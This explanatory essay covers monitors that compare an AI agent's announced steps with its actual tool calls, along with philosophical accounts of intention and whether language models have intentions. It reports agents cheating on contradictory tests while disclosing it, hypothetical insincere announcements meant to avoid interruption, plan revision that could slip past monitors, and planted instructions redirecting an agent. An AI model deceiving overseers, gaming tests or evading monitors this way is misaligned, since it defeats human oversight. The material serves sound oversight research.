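# Monitoring AI agents by comparing stated intentions with executed actions

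## How a monitor compares what an agent announces with what it does

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on software, for example by reading and editing files, running programs or sending messages. Many agents also describe their work as they go, and may write, just before running a command, that they are about to open a certain file or run the tests. An *announcement* is a statement, made before the agent acts, that names its next step. A *comparison monitor* compares each announcement with the action that follows and raises an alarm when the two do not match. The difference it measures is called a *mismatch*.

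Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy a project folder that has a subfolder called "build", which contains files generated by an earlier program. The agent writes "I will list the files in the build folder" and then runs a command that deletes them. In a log, the command alone would look unremarkable because clearing out old build files is a normal part of tidying, so it only looks odd when compared with what the agent said it would do.

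*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), a study of step-by-step records from coding agents, warned that a single mismatch between thought and action can make a task fail or raise its cost, and recommended explicit checks. Such checks also help an overseer who is worried about harm, because a command rarely reveals its purpose, and the overseer can compare it with what the agent announced.

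### The agent loop

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the end, and the model computes again. An agent generates both its sentences and its commands this way.

The *harness* is the program that turns some of this text into action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex. This harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model either returns a message for the user, which ends the turn, or requests a *tool call*, a structured command such as one to list the files in a folder. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer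 text. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the user gets a final message. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything on its own. It emits a request with a tool's name and arguments, and other code carries out the request.

Anthropic's *Define tools* shows a typical reply to a question about the weather and the time in San Francisco. The model offers to check both and then, in the same message, calls a weather tool with the city as its argument. Because the offer comes first, it was part of the model's input when the model generated the call. Likewise, in the build folder example, the model's input included its own words about listing files when it generated the delete command.

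The announcement ordinarily makes a listing command more likely, but it doesn't guarantee one. The model's input also includes the request to tidy up, the results of earlier calls and the harness's instructions, and any of these may favour deletion. The announcement is therefore one of several inputs to the action it describes, and experiments would have to measure how much it influences that action.

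### From announcement to alarm

A comparison monitor needs an announcement to check against the agent's actions, and agents do not always give one. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give upfront plans and progress updates, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* calls "tool preambles" and says help users follow a long task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggests asking for a short visible update before any tool call, mainly so that the product feels faster. The same guide describes a "commentary" label that separates these updates from final answers, which makes it clear which messages a monitor should read. Human readers are a poor substitute for a monitor because, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the display collapses these updates once the final answer appears.

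Agents announce their actions largely to keep users informed, and some actions come with no announcement. When a developer forces a tool call on the Claude models that allow it, the reply starts with the call, even if the developer asks for a sentence first. The GPT-5.5 guide includes a prompt that makes the model post its update before it begins any private reasoning. Because most of the deliberation comes after such an update, an overseer should expect that some announcements will, for innocent reasons, no longer match what the agent does.

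A harness can also make the announcement compulsory. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that is probably the closest thing to a working comparison monitor. It runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) only if the model also provides a type from a fixed list of seven and a reason of at least 20 characters. Three of the types, such as "collect-info", are for read-only commands. The other four, such as "change-state" and "cleanup", are for commands that alter something.

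Next, the monitor extracts an operation and an object from the announcement. In "I will list the files in the build folder", the operation is listing, which changes nothing, and the object is the build folder. The monitor then compares these with the call, using either a fixed rule or a second language model that judges whether they match.

EPISTEME uses rules to compare what an agent declares with what it does. It takes a fingerprint of every file in the agent's workspace before and after each call, and records a contradiction if a call declared read-only has changed a file. If our agent had declared "collect-info" and then deleted the build files, it would have failed this test. Suspicious wording in a command triggers only a warning, and Bobadilla and colleagues give good reasons for this difference. A delete command aimed at a missing file changes nothing, and a Python script can overwrite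 files without containing any suspicious word.

The designer of a rule-based monitor must decide how far an agent's actions may differ from its stated plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule-based verifier that looks for each declared step among the agent's actions, in order, and permits extra actions in between. This suits the paper's purpose of testing whether agents keep to the structure of a plan, but as an alarm it would miss an agent that listed the build files as announced and then deleted them before its next declared step. A strict rule would raise a false alarm on Anthropic's weather example, where the agent offers to check the weather and the time but the only call shown afterward fetches the weather.

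A second model handles paraphrase better. It can match "let me see what's in build" to a command that searches the folder for files. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *When Agents Look the Same*, when they traced which tool result had supplied the argument of a later call. Plain string matching produced too many false hits because dates and common identifiers coincide by chance, so they used a language model to judge each candidate. However, the judging model also makes mistakes, so a mismatch it reports may not be real.

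When the monitor finds a mismatch, it can log it and let the agent carry on, which is EPISTEME's default for research. It can also pause the agent until a person approves, or block the call. *Soteria* (2026) blocks a call when an agent attempts a step that a formally verified plan does not allow at that point. The harness then returns an error listing the permitted actions. In the example that *Soteria* traces, the model then corrected itself.

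The best evidence of what a command does is its effect, which a monitor can observe only after the command has run. To block a command before it runs, EPISTEME's stricter mode relies on the weaker evidence of the command's wording, refusing a "read-only" call that contains a deleting or writing operation. This would catch our agent if it used an ordinary delete command. If the deletion were inside a script, the harness would detect it only after the files were gone, and could at best restore them from a copy.

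### What counts as the announcement

Agents most naturally announce their actions in free text, but programs read free text less reliably than any other form. Anthropic tells developers that the phrasing varies and that their code should not depend on it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker and compared the decision in each model's text with the move it made. One method searched the text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match. It often picked the wrong move, because a player's reasoning also mentions moves it goes on to reject ("I could call here, but raising is stronger"). When Wang read the decision from a dedicated line instead, the share of decisions that appeared inconsistent fell from over a fifth to under 2 percent.

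That dedicated line is the second form, a tagged decision. It consists of the word DECISION followed by fold, check, call or raise. Matching it to the action is trivial if the model writes the line, but one of Wang's three models did so in only 62 percent of its responses. Tags also suit poker because it has very few moves. Shell commands are open-ended, so any fixed list of tags for them has to be coarse. EPISTEME's "change-state" applies equally to deleting the build folder and deleting the source code, and an overseer could tell which one the agent intended only from the free-text reason.

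A structured plan lists several steps in advance, in a format that software can read. Codex, for instance, has a tool that the model uses to file and update a plan. Stated intentions are easy to extract from such a plan, but matching them to actions is harder, because the agent learns things as it works and may have good reason to change course. A monitor that compares its actions only with the original plan will flag these justified changes. If the monitor instead accepts every revision, an agent could avoid detection by revising the plan just before departing from it.

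Many models generate private reasoning before their visible reply. It often contains more about the coming action than the visible message does, but like the poker players' text, it is full of options the model considers and drops. Outsiders mostly cannot read it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers get a summary written by a different model or, by default on many models, nothing. A monitor that compares a tool call with such a summary cannot easily tell whether a mismatch came from the agent or from the summariser. The same documentation describes short progress updates that arrive just before the tool call they introduce. These are more useful for the comparison, and when they are specific, they are about as good as free-text announcements get. In the documentation's example, an update mentions editing a file called auth.py to add a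 missing call, and an edit command follows immediately.

### Three places where word and deed can part

Between an agent's reasoning and a change on the disk there are three links, and each can break separately.

The first link is between the reasoning and the announcement. In one of Wang's poker hands, the model estimated its chance of winning at 42 percent and calculated that a call needed only a 16.7 percent chance to break even. It restated its rule to raise whenever its estimated chance exceeded the break-even chance by more than five percentage points. It then announced a call, although the rule required a raise. If the model then calls, its action matches its announcement, so a monitor that compares only those two won't detect that the announcement contradicted the reasoning.

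The second link, which comparison monitors are designed to check, runs from the announcement to the call that the model emits. On the simplest account, the build-folder agent fails at this link because it announces a list operation but emits a delete command.

The third runs from the emitted call to what happens on the machine. Suppose the agent calls a script named "show_build", which lists the files but then, because of a programming error, deletes them. The call matches the announcement, but the files are gone. A monitor that reads only the call will miss this. One that checks effects, as EPISTEME does, will catch it, but from the effects alone it cannot tell whether the model chose the wrong command or the tool malfunctioned. Recording the emitted call alongside its effects lets an investigator distinguish these cases afterwards.

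Watching for error messages cannot replace these checks. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a lightweight monitor that looks for failures in execution. In 374 runs with a deliberately corrupted but well-formed call, the monitor's first layer fired 3.2 percent of the time, about as often as on the same tasks without the corruption (3.5 percent), because the corrupted calls still ran. The monitor also could not detect an agent that made up a tool result without calling any tool, since there was no call to inspect. Similarly, a comparison monitor that runs only when a call arrives will miss an agent that announces a listing and then does nothing, unless the monitor also tracks announcements still waiting for an action.

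### Checking against the announcement or against the request

Much of the monitoring that engineers now build compares an agent's action with what the user asked for, rather than with what the agent announced. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) turns the user's request into a list of what is authorised, such as actions, recipients and file paths, and checks each argument of a proposed call against it. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses a judging model to check, before every call that would change something, whether the user requested it or an error message requires it. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 5 percent or less, the call goes back to the agent.

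*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also belongs in this family, although its method would suit either comparison. It is designed to rescue failed runs. After a failure, it diagnoses the cause, writes guidance for a second attempt, and supervises that attempt in three stages called Check, Decide and Inject. One check measures drift by converting the agent's current action and its "active intent", meaning the original task plus the guidance, into embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together) and measuring the distance between them. The threshold varies with the stakes, from 0.35 for destructive actions to 0.55 for gathering information, with 0.50 for everything else. A running average smooths the scores so that one exploratory step does not trigger an intervention. If the newest score has a weight of 0.3, as in the usual formula, a single step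 scoring 0.8 after a run of 0.2s raises the average to 0.38, which is high enough to flag only a destructive action, such as a deletion. A second model then reviews the high-risk cases.

AgentTether's Decide stage discards weakly supported alarms and enforces a pause between interventions. Its Inject stage appends a correction to the tool's result before the model reads it. The tool has already run, so the correction can improve the next step but cannot save the build folder. On 83 banking tasks that an agent had first failed, run-time supervision rescued 13 that guidance alone had not, but failed on 3 that guidance alone had rescued. Those 3 failures averaged 29.3 interventions per task, compared with 11.3 for the 13 successes, which suggests that too many interventions can keep an agent from doing the right thing. Most of the helpful interventions were reminders about unfinished corrections,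 so the result is weak evidence for the drift score itself.

To turn this design into a comparison monitor, an engineer would replace the active intent with the agent's announcement and move the check to before the tool runs. The distance score might then need replacing, because an embedding could well place "list the files in the build folder" close to "delete the files in the build folder", which has similar subject matter.

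Checking an action against the request and checking it against the announcement can give opposite results. The build-folder agent may have done what the developer wanted, in which case it passes the check against the request and fails the check against the announcement. An agent that announces "I will delete the source code" and does so fails the first check and passes the second. This second case is common in the one experiment that bears on it directly. Bobadilla and colleagues gave two models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. The agents cheated in 49 runs. They disclosed the cheat in their stated reasons in 44 of those runs, and the declared type conflicted with the observed effects in only 3. The last figure is low partly because most of the cheating went through file-editing tools, for which EPISTEME assigns the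 type itself, so the agent declares no type that its actions could contradict. Even so, anyone who read only the mismatches would have missed nearly all of the cheating.

A mismatch means different things depending on whether the announcement is an intention or a prediction. Suppose an agent announces "I will list the files in the build folder" and then deletes them. On the *intention reading*, the announcement expresses what the agent has settled on doing, as it would from a person. The fault is then in the action, not the announcement, and the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe called this a *mistake in performance*. On the *prediction reading*, the announcement is a forecast of what the agent will do, like one an observer might make. The forecast was false, but a false forecast doesn't establish whether the deletion was wrong.

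## The announcement as an expression of intention

Someone who reaches for her coat and says "I am going to take a walk" is ordinarily telling people what she has decided to do, while a student who says "I am going to fail this exam" is ordinarily estimating her chances. The two sentences have the same grammar, and both turn out false if the walk or the failure never happens. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) asked what separates the two kinds of statement. Her answer underlies the intention reading, which treats an agent's "I will list the files in the build folder" as a statement of what the agent has decided to do, like the one about the walk.

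### Reasons and evidence

Grammar can't distinguish a prediction from an expression of intention, because the same sentence can be either, and Anscombe thought it useless to look for an inner experience that distinguishes them. She looked at how the speaker would back up the statement. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, illustrates this with the exam sentence. If asked why she is going to fail, the student may answer that she has failed every other exam in the course. That is evidence, so her sentence was a prediction. Or she may answer that she wants to annoy her parents. That is hardly evidence that she will fail, but it explains why failing attracts her, so her sentence was an expression of intention.

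Speaks notes that the student might also answer "Because I always do what I want", which looks like evidence. But unless she already intends to fail, this answer doesn't support the claim that she will, so the distinction still holds.

If asked why it is going to list the files, the build-folder agent would typically answer that it wants to see what is safe to remove, which is a reason for listing them. It could instead reply that agents with tidying tasks list the files first nine times out of ten. That would be better evidence that a listing is coming, but a strange answer to the question. The developer also treats the announcement as a decision. She can leave the agent alone for a minute because listing files does no harm.

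This supports the intention reading, but only to a limited extent. Language models learn from text in which people justify their plans with reasons, so a model would probably answer in this way whether or not it had decided on anything. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research reports on the inner workings of language models, makes the same point about introspection. The training data include people describing their own minds, and a model can imitate these descriptions without examining anything inside itself, although the article allows that models may sometimes genuinely introspect. The agent's answer therefore shows that the announcement is presented as an expression of intention, but whether it is one depends on how it relates to the action.

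### The shopping list and the detective's list

Anscombe illustrated that relation with the example of a man who goes shopping with a list. A detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists contain the same words.

Suppose the shopping list has "butter" on it and the man comes home with margarine. The mistake is in what he bought, and he can correct it by going back for butter but not by changing the list. If the detective's list has "butter" on it and the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the list, and the detective should correct it. Anscombe wrote of the shopper's kind of error that "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, 2009).

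If an announcement expresses an intention, it is like the shopping list. If the agent announces that it will list files and then deletes them, the deletion needs correcting. Editing the log to read "I will delete the files" would remove the mismatch, but the developer would still be without her files. A detective's list doesn't determine what the shopper should buy, so the shopper does nothing wrong by buying something the detective failed to write down.

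### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe also thought that people have "knowledge without observation" of their own intentional actions, a term she meant to exclude inference from evidence as well. A man usually knows whether his knee is bent without working it out from a tingle in the knee. In the same way, someone writing a letter can say what she is doing without looking. Anscombe called the knowledge that an agent has of her own action in doing it *practical knowledge*.

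One of Anscombe's examples is a man who directs a project without seeing it. He knows what the workers are doing because he gave the orders. Anscombe herself asked how this can be knowledge if the workers don't carry out the orders.

A language model with tools is in much the same position as this director. It emits a call and cannot see the disk until the harness returns a result. If it knows before then that it is listing files, it knows this in the same way the director knows what he is doing. The faulty "show_build" script, which lists the files and then deletes them, is like workers who do something other than what the director ordered.

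Donald Davidson argued, against Anscombe, that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. His example is a man who is making ten carbon copies as he writes. The man may be intentionally making all ten without knowing that the pressure of his pen is carrying the writing through the carbon paper to the last sheet. He knows only that he is trying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an example about the future from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which a man intends to mail his bills on the way to work but doesn't believe that he will, because he knows he is forgetful.

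Some philosophers reply that the copier intends only to *try* to make ten copies, and he does know that he is trying. But then if he tries and makes only nine, he has done everything he intended, which seems wrong. And the forgetful man may not even believe that he will try.

Another reply is that a person can be doing something he never finishes. "He is crossing the road" can be true of a man who never reaches the other side. Likewise, the copier can know that he *is making* ten copies, even if he may have to go over the faint ones again. This reply works well for actions under way but less well for announcements, which concern actions that have not begun. One can also weaken the link between intention and belief, so that forming an intention only makes a person more confident than he would otherwise be.

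Speaks favours the philosopher Kieran Setiya's reply that anyone who does something intentionally does at least *something* in the belief that he is doing it. The copier may be unsure about the tenth sheet, but he knows that he is writing. Speaks points out that this weaker principle can't pick out which actions are intentional, as Anscombe wanted such knowledge to do. Someone who flips a light switch and so alerts a burglar knows that she is flipping the switch, but she doesn't alert the burglar intentionally.

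Setiya's version of the definition suits a comparison monitor well, and an overseer doesn't need Anscombe's full one. In terms of the carbon-copy example, emitting the call corresponds to writing, and the effect on the disk corresponds to the copies. It is reasonable to hold an agent to its announcement of the call, which is its own output, and to be more forgiving about effects that depend on scripts and file systems. But the intention reading also makes its strongest claim about the call, because it implies that a model that announces a listing and emits a delete command was wrong about the one thing it should have known without looking.

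### What it takes to have settled on something

The shopping list example shows what an intention does when it is time to act. Bratman's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, covers the time before that. An intention controls conduct, while even a strong desire may not. People tend to keep an intention without reconsidering it, and they reason from it when they make further plans. Once the agent has settled on listing the files, it only has to decide how to do it, for instance which command to use and whether to include hidden files.

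*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a textbook treatment that follows Bratman, adds two roles for intentions. Existing intentions limit which new ones an agent adopts, so an agent that intends to list the files should not adopt a plan that would remove them first. Agents also keep track of whether their attempts succeed. After a mismatch, an overseer can therefore check whether the agent notices that the files are gone, as it should if it really meant to list them.

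Commitments of this kind are useful because people can't constantly rethink what to do, and because long projects require them to coordinate with their later selves and with others. An announcement lets whoever reads it plan around the commitment too. A developer who sees "I will list the files" may decide her backup can wait.

It can still be rational to revise an intention. On Bratman's account, plans are partial, and people fill them in as circumstances change and can abandon them. Suppose the agent has announced that it will delete the build folder and then finds in it the only copy of a report that the developer wrote by hand. It should drop the plan, because going ahead would match its announcement but destroy the report. Several philosophers have raised the more general worry that a person who resists reconsideration may become insensitive to new moral reasons.

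Bratman also denied that forming an intention gives a person an additional reason to carry it out. If it did, people could justify a bad decision merely by making it. Likewise, if an AI agent's announcement counted as a reason for the announced step, a reckless agent could strengthen its case for deleting the source code by announcing the deletion first.

Timing matters because a sensible change of plan is usually a response to new information. In Anthropic's weather example, the announcement and the call are in the same message, and the model receives no tool result between them. If the build-folder agent announces a listing and deletes the files in the same message, it has received no new information about the folder, so only its own further reasoning could have changed the plan. A departure from a plan the agent filed ten tool calls earlier is much easier to explain as a sensible revision,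 since the agent has received ten results since then.

### Four things a mismatch can be

Anscombe's remarks provide most of the categories needed to classify mismatches between stated intentions and actions. She noted that "I am going to do it" can be false because the speaker is lying or because she doesn't carry out her intention. In a passage that Speaks quotes, she gave two ordinary explanations for why a person doesn't do what he intended: something prevents him, or he changes his mind. The man with the margarine adds a third explanation, that the person makes a mistake.

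On the intention reading, a mismatch between an agent's announcement and its action has four possible explanations, apart from errors by the monitor. If the agent did not have the intention when it announced it, the announcement was insincere. If it had the intention then but not when it acted, it changed its mind. If it still had the intention when it acted, either it made a mistake in carrying it out or something outside the agent prevented or altered the action.

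In a mistake in performance, the agent correctly announces what it intends to do but issues the wrong command. For example, it decides to list the build files but emits a delete command, perhaps because it has just run six deletions elsewhere and the seventh call follows the pattern. If the developer asked why it had deleted the files, the truthful answer would be that it didn't know it was deleting them. For Anscombe, that answer shows that the deletion was not intentional.

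To a monitor, this case looks the same as one in which the agent has a false belief about what a command does. Suppose the agent believes that the project's "clean" command only displays old files, and runs it for that reason. It runs the command it meant to run, but is wrong about what the command does. Anscombe distinguished such errors from mistakes in performance. The remedy is also different, since someone has to tell the agent what the command does.

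In a change of mind, the agent announces that it will list the files, but then decides there is no point in looking at them because the build program can recreate them at any time, and deletes them. The announcement matched the agent's intention when the agent wrote it but was out of date when the command ran. The deletion is intentional, and the agent can give a reason for it, perhaps a good one. The developer can still complain that the agent never announced the deletion, since she was relying on it to list the files.

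An agent's intention stays the same when something outside it interferes, as when the harness refuses to run a list command the agent has emitted, or when the agent calls the faulty "show_build" script. Speaks distinguishes a "Why?" that asks for someone's reasons from one that asks for a cause, such as a blown fuse when the lights go out. In these examples, only a cause explains why the announced action did not happen.

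Malicious instructions are harder to classify. If an attacker plants text in a file and the agent adopts a new aim after reading it, the cause is external, but it works by changing what the agent intends. The case is therefore a change of mind, even though the investigator will want to look for the attacker.

When an announcement is insincere, the fault lies in the statement rather than in the action. The agent has already decided to delete the files but writes that it will list them, so that the developer won't interrupt. Its action carries out its intention, but its statement misreports that intention. The detective's list is wrong for a different reason, which is that the detective misjudges the facts. An announcement can also mislead without being false, because one action has many true descriptions. Anscombe's man at a pump, for example, is both refilling a house's water supply and poisoning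 the people inside.

When an agent announces a listing command but issues a deletion command, the monitor raises the same alarm whether the agent slipped, changed its mind or lied. An overseer who reads the announcement as an expression of intention knows that these are the possible explanations, but she needs further evidence to choose between them.

### Whether language-model agents have intentions

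All four explanations assume that the agent has intentions, because an agent can't fail to carry out a decision, revise it or lie about it unless it has made one.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They look for internal states that represent the world and for robust dispositions to act. They are fairly confident that models have internal states of this kind. These states carry information about the world and affect what the model writes, and some have a structure that mirrors their subject, as in a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone.

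Goldstein and Levinstein's strongest evidence on dispositions to act comes from agents. A coding agent breaks a large objective into parts, writes and tests code, and tries again when a plan fails. It often writes out a plan in bullet points and then follows it. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, so they can easily describe such an agent as believing things about the code, wanting to satisfy the user and intending to carry out its current plan. Representationalists also require internal states that play the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein think the representationalists' question will be easier to settle, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

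They also list several shortfalls. An agent's goals come from the user's prompt. Each session starts afresh, so the agent builds up no lasting set of beliefs. Training, standing instructions and user requests all shape its behaviour, with no clear order of priority. They consider instability potentially the most serious shortfall, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can produce very different behaviour. They do not reach a verdict.

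Instability is a more serious problem for announcements than external goals or the lack of lasting memory. If the agent announces a listing when told to "tidy the folder" but a deletion when told to "clean up the folder", with nothing else changed, it is hard to believe that either announcement expresses a settled decision about what to do with the folder. Goals that come from outside are no great obstacle, since a shopper can intend to buy everything on a list that someone else wrote. Nor is the lack of lasting memory, because an intention to list some files has to last only until the agent lists them.

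Goldstein and Levinstein offer two possible replies. Each session may be a separate agent with its own aims, or a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, may underlie all the variation, and what the model writes differs from what it believes. The second reply should worry an overseer, because it defends the claim that the agent has intentions by treating its statements as lies.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* provides some evidence of stability in a simple setting. It tested an agent that had to reach a goal on a two-dimensional grid, and the agent's performance held up when the researchers transformed the grid in ways that left the task equally difficult. A grid is much simpler than a software project, though, and the paper states that no established method exists for attributing goals to such agents.

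### Looking for intentions inside the model

The philosopher Iwan Williams looks for intentions among a model's internal representations. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, his paper *Intention-like representations in language models?* finds that some representations resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. Williams explained the details in *Iwan Williams: Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast.

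Williams uses five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. Intentions have a directive function, meaning that they are meant to change the world to fit them. Intending to put beer in the fridge is directive in this sense, while believing that there is beer in the fridge is not. Intentions can also concern the distant future, which Williams calls distality, and they can be abstract, leaving many details open. Finally, they involve commitment and are used in further planning. Williams draws heavily on Bratman for these last two properties.

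His first candidate is the function vector. If a prompt contains the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old" and then the word "up", a model will usually continue with "down". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that a compact internal vector represents the task and triggers it in quite different contexts. When researchers added the vector for opposites while a model processed the word "common" with no examples, the model produced "rare".

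The second candidate comes from research at Anthropic on how Claude writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, and it influenced both the last word of that line and the words leading up to it. Researchers call a representation that promotes a particular output an output feature.

Williams finds a fairly strong case for distality, abstraction and planning, with caveats. Directive function is more complicated. Both candidates cause behaviour, but on a stricter view a thing's function is what some process selected it for, as evolution selected hearts for pumping blood. Training a model to predict the next word of existing text selects for good prediction, and the power to direct the model's own writing may be only a side effect. Models also trained on text they generate themselves may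 meet the stricter standard.

The candidates fall furthest short on commitment. An agent with an intention has chosen one course of action from among competing desires and keeps to it unless there is a reason to reconsider. A representation that makes one word more likely, while others do the same for rival words, would be closer to a desire. A comparison monitor needs commitment most, because if the agent has not committed itself to the listing, the deletion doesn't break any commitment.

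*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) later re-examined function vectors and found that the parts of a model that encode an abstract relation, such as being opposites, differ from the parts that drive its behaviour on the task. By analogy, a researcher might find a clear representation of "list the files" inside an agent without finding what produces its next command. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that, in standard cases, interpretability tools do not support identifying internal states as beliefs, desires or intentions by matching them to the typical roles of those attitudes. Also, neither of Williams's candidates comes from an agent that announces a tool call and then makes it.

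### Inferring intentions from behaviour

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that an overseer can test without looking inside the model. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice intends to make her plants grow by watering them, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

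In simplified form, the main condition is an inequality:

*expected utility of the chosen action ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with outcomes Y fixed as the chosen action would have made them*

*Utility* measures how good the results are for the agent. Y must also be as small as possible, so that it includes only outcomes that were part of the reason for acting.

Suppose an agent deletes the build folder. This frees disk space, which is worth 10 points to the agent, and destroys an old log that the agent doesn't care about. The effort subtracts 1 point, so deleting the folder scores 9 and leaving it alone scores 0. If the space were going to be freed anyway, leaving the folder alone would score 10 and the agent would not delete it, so the agent intended to free the space. If the log were going to be lost anyway, leaving the folder alone would still score 0 and the agent would still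 delete it, so losing the log was a side effect.

Overseers can't observe an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition of intention, in which an experimenter fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy whatever the experimenter fixes, and changes policy only for a strict improvement. They apply the test to an agent that other researchers had trained on a video game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level. When those researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin.

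Ward and colleagues also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said the word, but carried on when the user said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it worked towards "monkey" first and then moved on, so by their definition it intended the means as well as the end.

An example from Ward and colleagues shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Because its behaviour changed when the outcome was fixed, a naive application of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until it saw the name, or that it may have recognised them all along but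 given more weight to avoiding harm once C-4 was explicitly mentioned. In either case, the added sentence did more than fix the outcome. They also concede that it is unclear how far language models choose optimally on the basis of a causal model of the world, which the definition assumes.

The definition covers the intention *with which* an agent acts. Ward and colleagues distinguish this from an intention for the future, which an announcement would express, so their results do not establish that announcements express intentions. Their method could still help to classify mismatches between announcements and actions. Suppose the build-folder agent announced that it would list the files but deleted them instead. The overseer could restore the folder and rerun the task with a list of its contents already in the prompt. If the agent no longer runs the delete command, it probably wanted to know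 what was in the folder, and the deletion was a mistake in performance. If it deletes the files again, it probably intended the deletion. This would not show whether it had changed its mind or had been insincere from the start, because in both cases it intends the deletion by the time it acts. The C-4 problem applies here too. A list of obviously outdated files might itself persuade an agent to delete them, so the overseer would need many reruns, including some in which the list gives no hint that the files are old.

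## The announcement as a prediction

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a document. On the prediction reading, when an agent writes "I will list the files in the build folder", the model has produced a likely continuation of the record so far, and the sentence serves as an estimate of what the record will contain next. This reading applies whether or not the agent has committed to the action, so it avoids the doubts about commitment that affect the intention reading.

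### A model that continues the record

After this first phase, developers train the model further to be a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that this later training leaves the basic picture intact. To predict how a story continues, a model has to work out what the characters believe and want. In one of the paper's examples, a former colleague asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and the model continues the story by having him write a lukewarm reference. A chat is also a story of this kind, with a character called the Assistant. Later training refines the model's representation of that character, and the model still predicts what the character would say and do.

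Some announcements by AI agents are hard to explain except as predictions of what a speaker would say next. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It's difficult to see what a program without a body could have intended by this, but the promise is an ordinary next line in a conversation between a shopkeeper and a customer.

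On this view, the model predicts the announcement and the tool call as successive parts of one record. People who write that they are about to list some files usually do so, and the model has learned from what people write, so its tool calls usually match its announcements. An announcement can also make the matching call more likely, because it is part of the input from which the model generates the call.

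Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The model may only simulate the Assistant, or it may also have aims of its own that playing the Assistant serves. They also think it is sensible to attribute goals to the character, even if not to the model. For example, David wants to protect his chances, whether or not the model that writes his lines has that goal.

### Sampling and choosing

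Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models have no commitments and so cannot be morally responsible. In Keshet's view, responsibility requires the ability to commit oneself, which in turn requires states that mean something to the agent itself and the ability to regard its actions as its own. Keshet holds that language models have neither.

A thermometer that shows 22°C illustrates the first requirement. The display is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the number is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. By the same reasoning, an agent's announcement "I will list the files" is about listing files only to the people who read it.

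The title refers to how software picks each token, usually by a random draw weighted by the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a listing in one run and a deletion in another. Keshet argues that this randomness produces variety but not authorship, because nothing in the process weighs the alternatives and endorses one. In Keshet's view, reasoning before the answer doesn't change this, since the model produces the reasoning in the same way.

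Random sampling is weaker evidence than it seems that an agent has no commitments. An operator can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token. If an agent run this way has no commitments, sampling can't be the reason, and if it does have them, a little randomness at the last step would hardly remove them.

Keshet also states that training involves no sampling and that models learn only the statistical patterns of language. This is true of the first phase, but developers train many agents further by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and successful behaviour becomes more likely. For example, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate While You Reason*, sampled eight attempts at each task, scored them, and adjusted the model towards those that did better than the rest of their group. The agent's own sampled tool calls therefore shaped what it did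 later. Training selected its behaviour partly for its results, though this doesn't prove that the agent has commitments.

The best reply is that an overseer needs only a much weaker kind of commitment than the kind Keshet denies. For oversight, a commitment is a state that controls what the agent does next and that the agent doesn't drop without a reason. Researchers can test for such a state, and an agent could have one without deserving blame for anything. Keshet answers functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, by saying that human-like inputs and outputs do not show that a system's states mean anything to it. But those roles include ones inside the system, so this answer does not refute the more demanding version of functionalism.

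Keshet could still say that the Assistant's goals, like David's, exist only for readers. In practice, though, the Assistant's delete command removes real files, so unlike David's reference, it can harm people outside the story.

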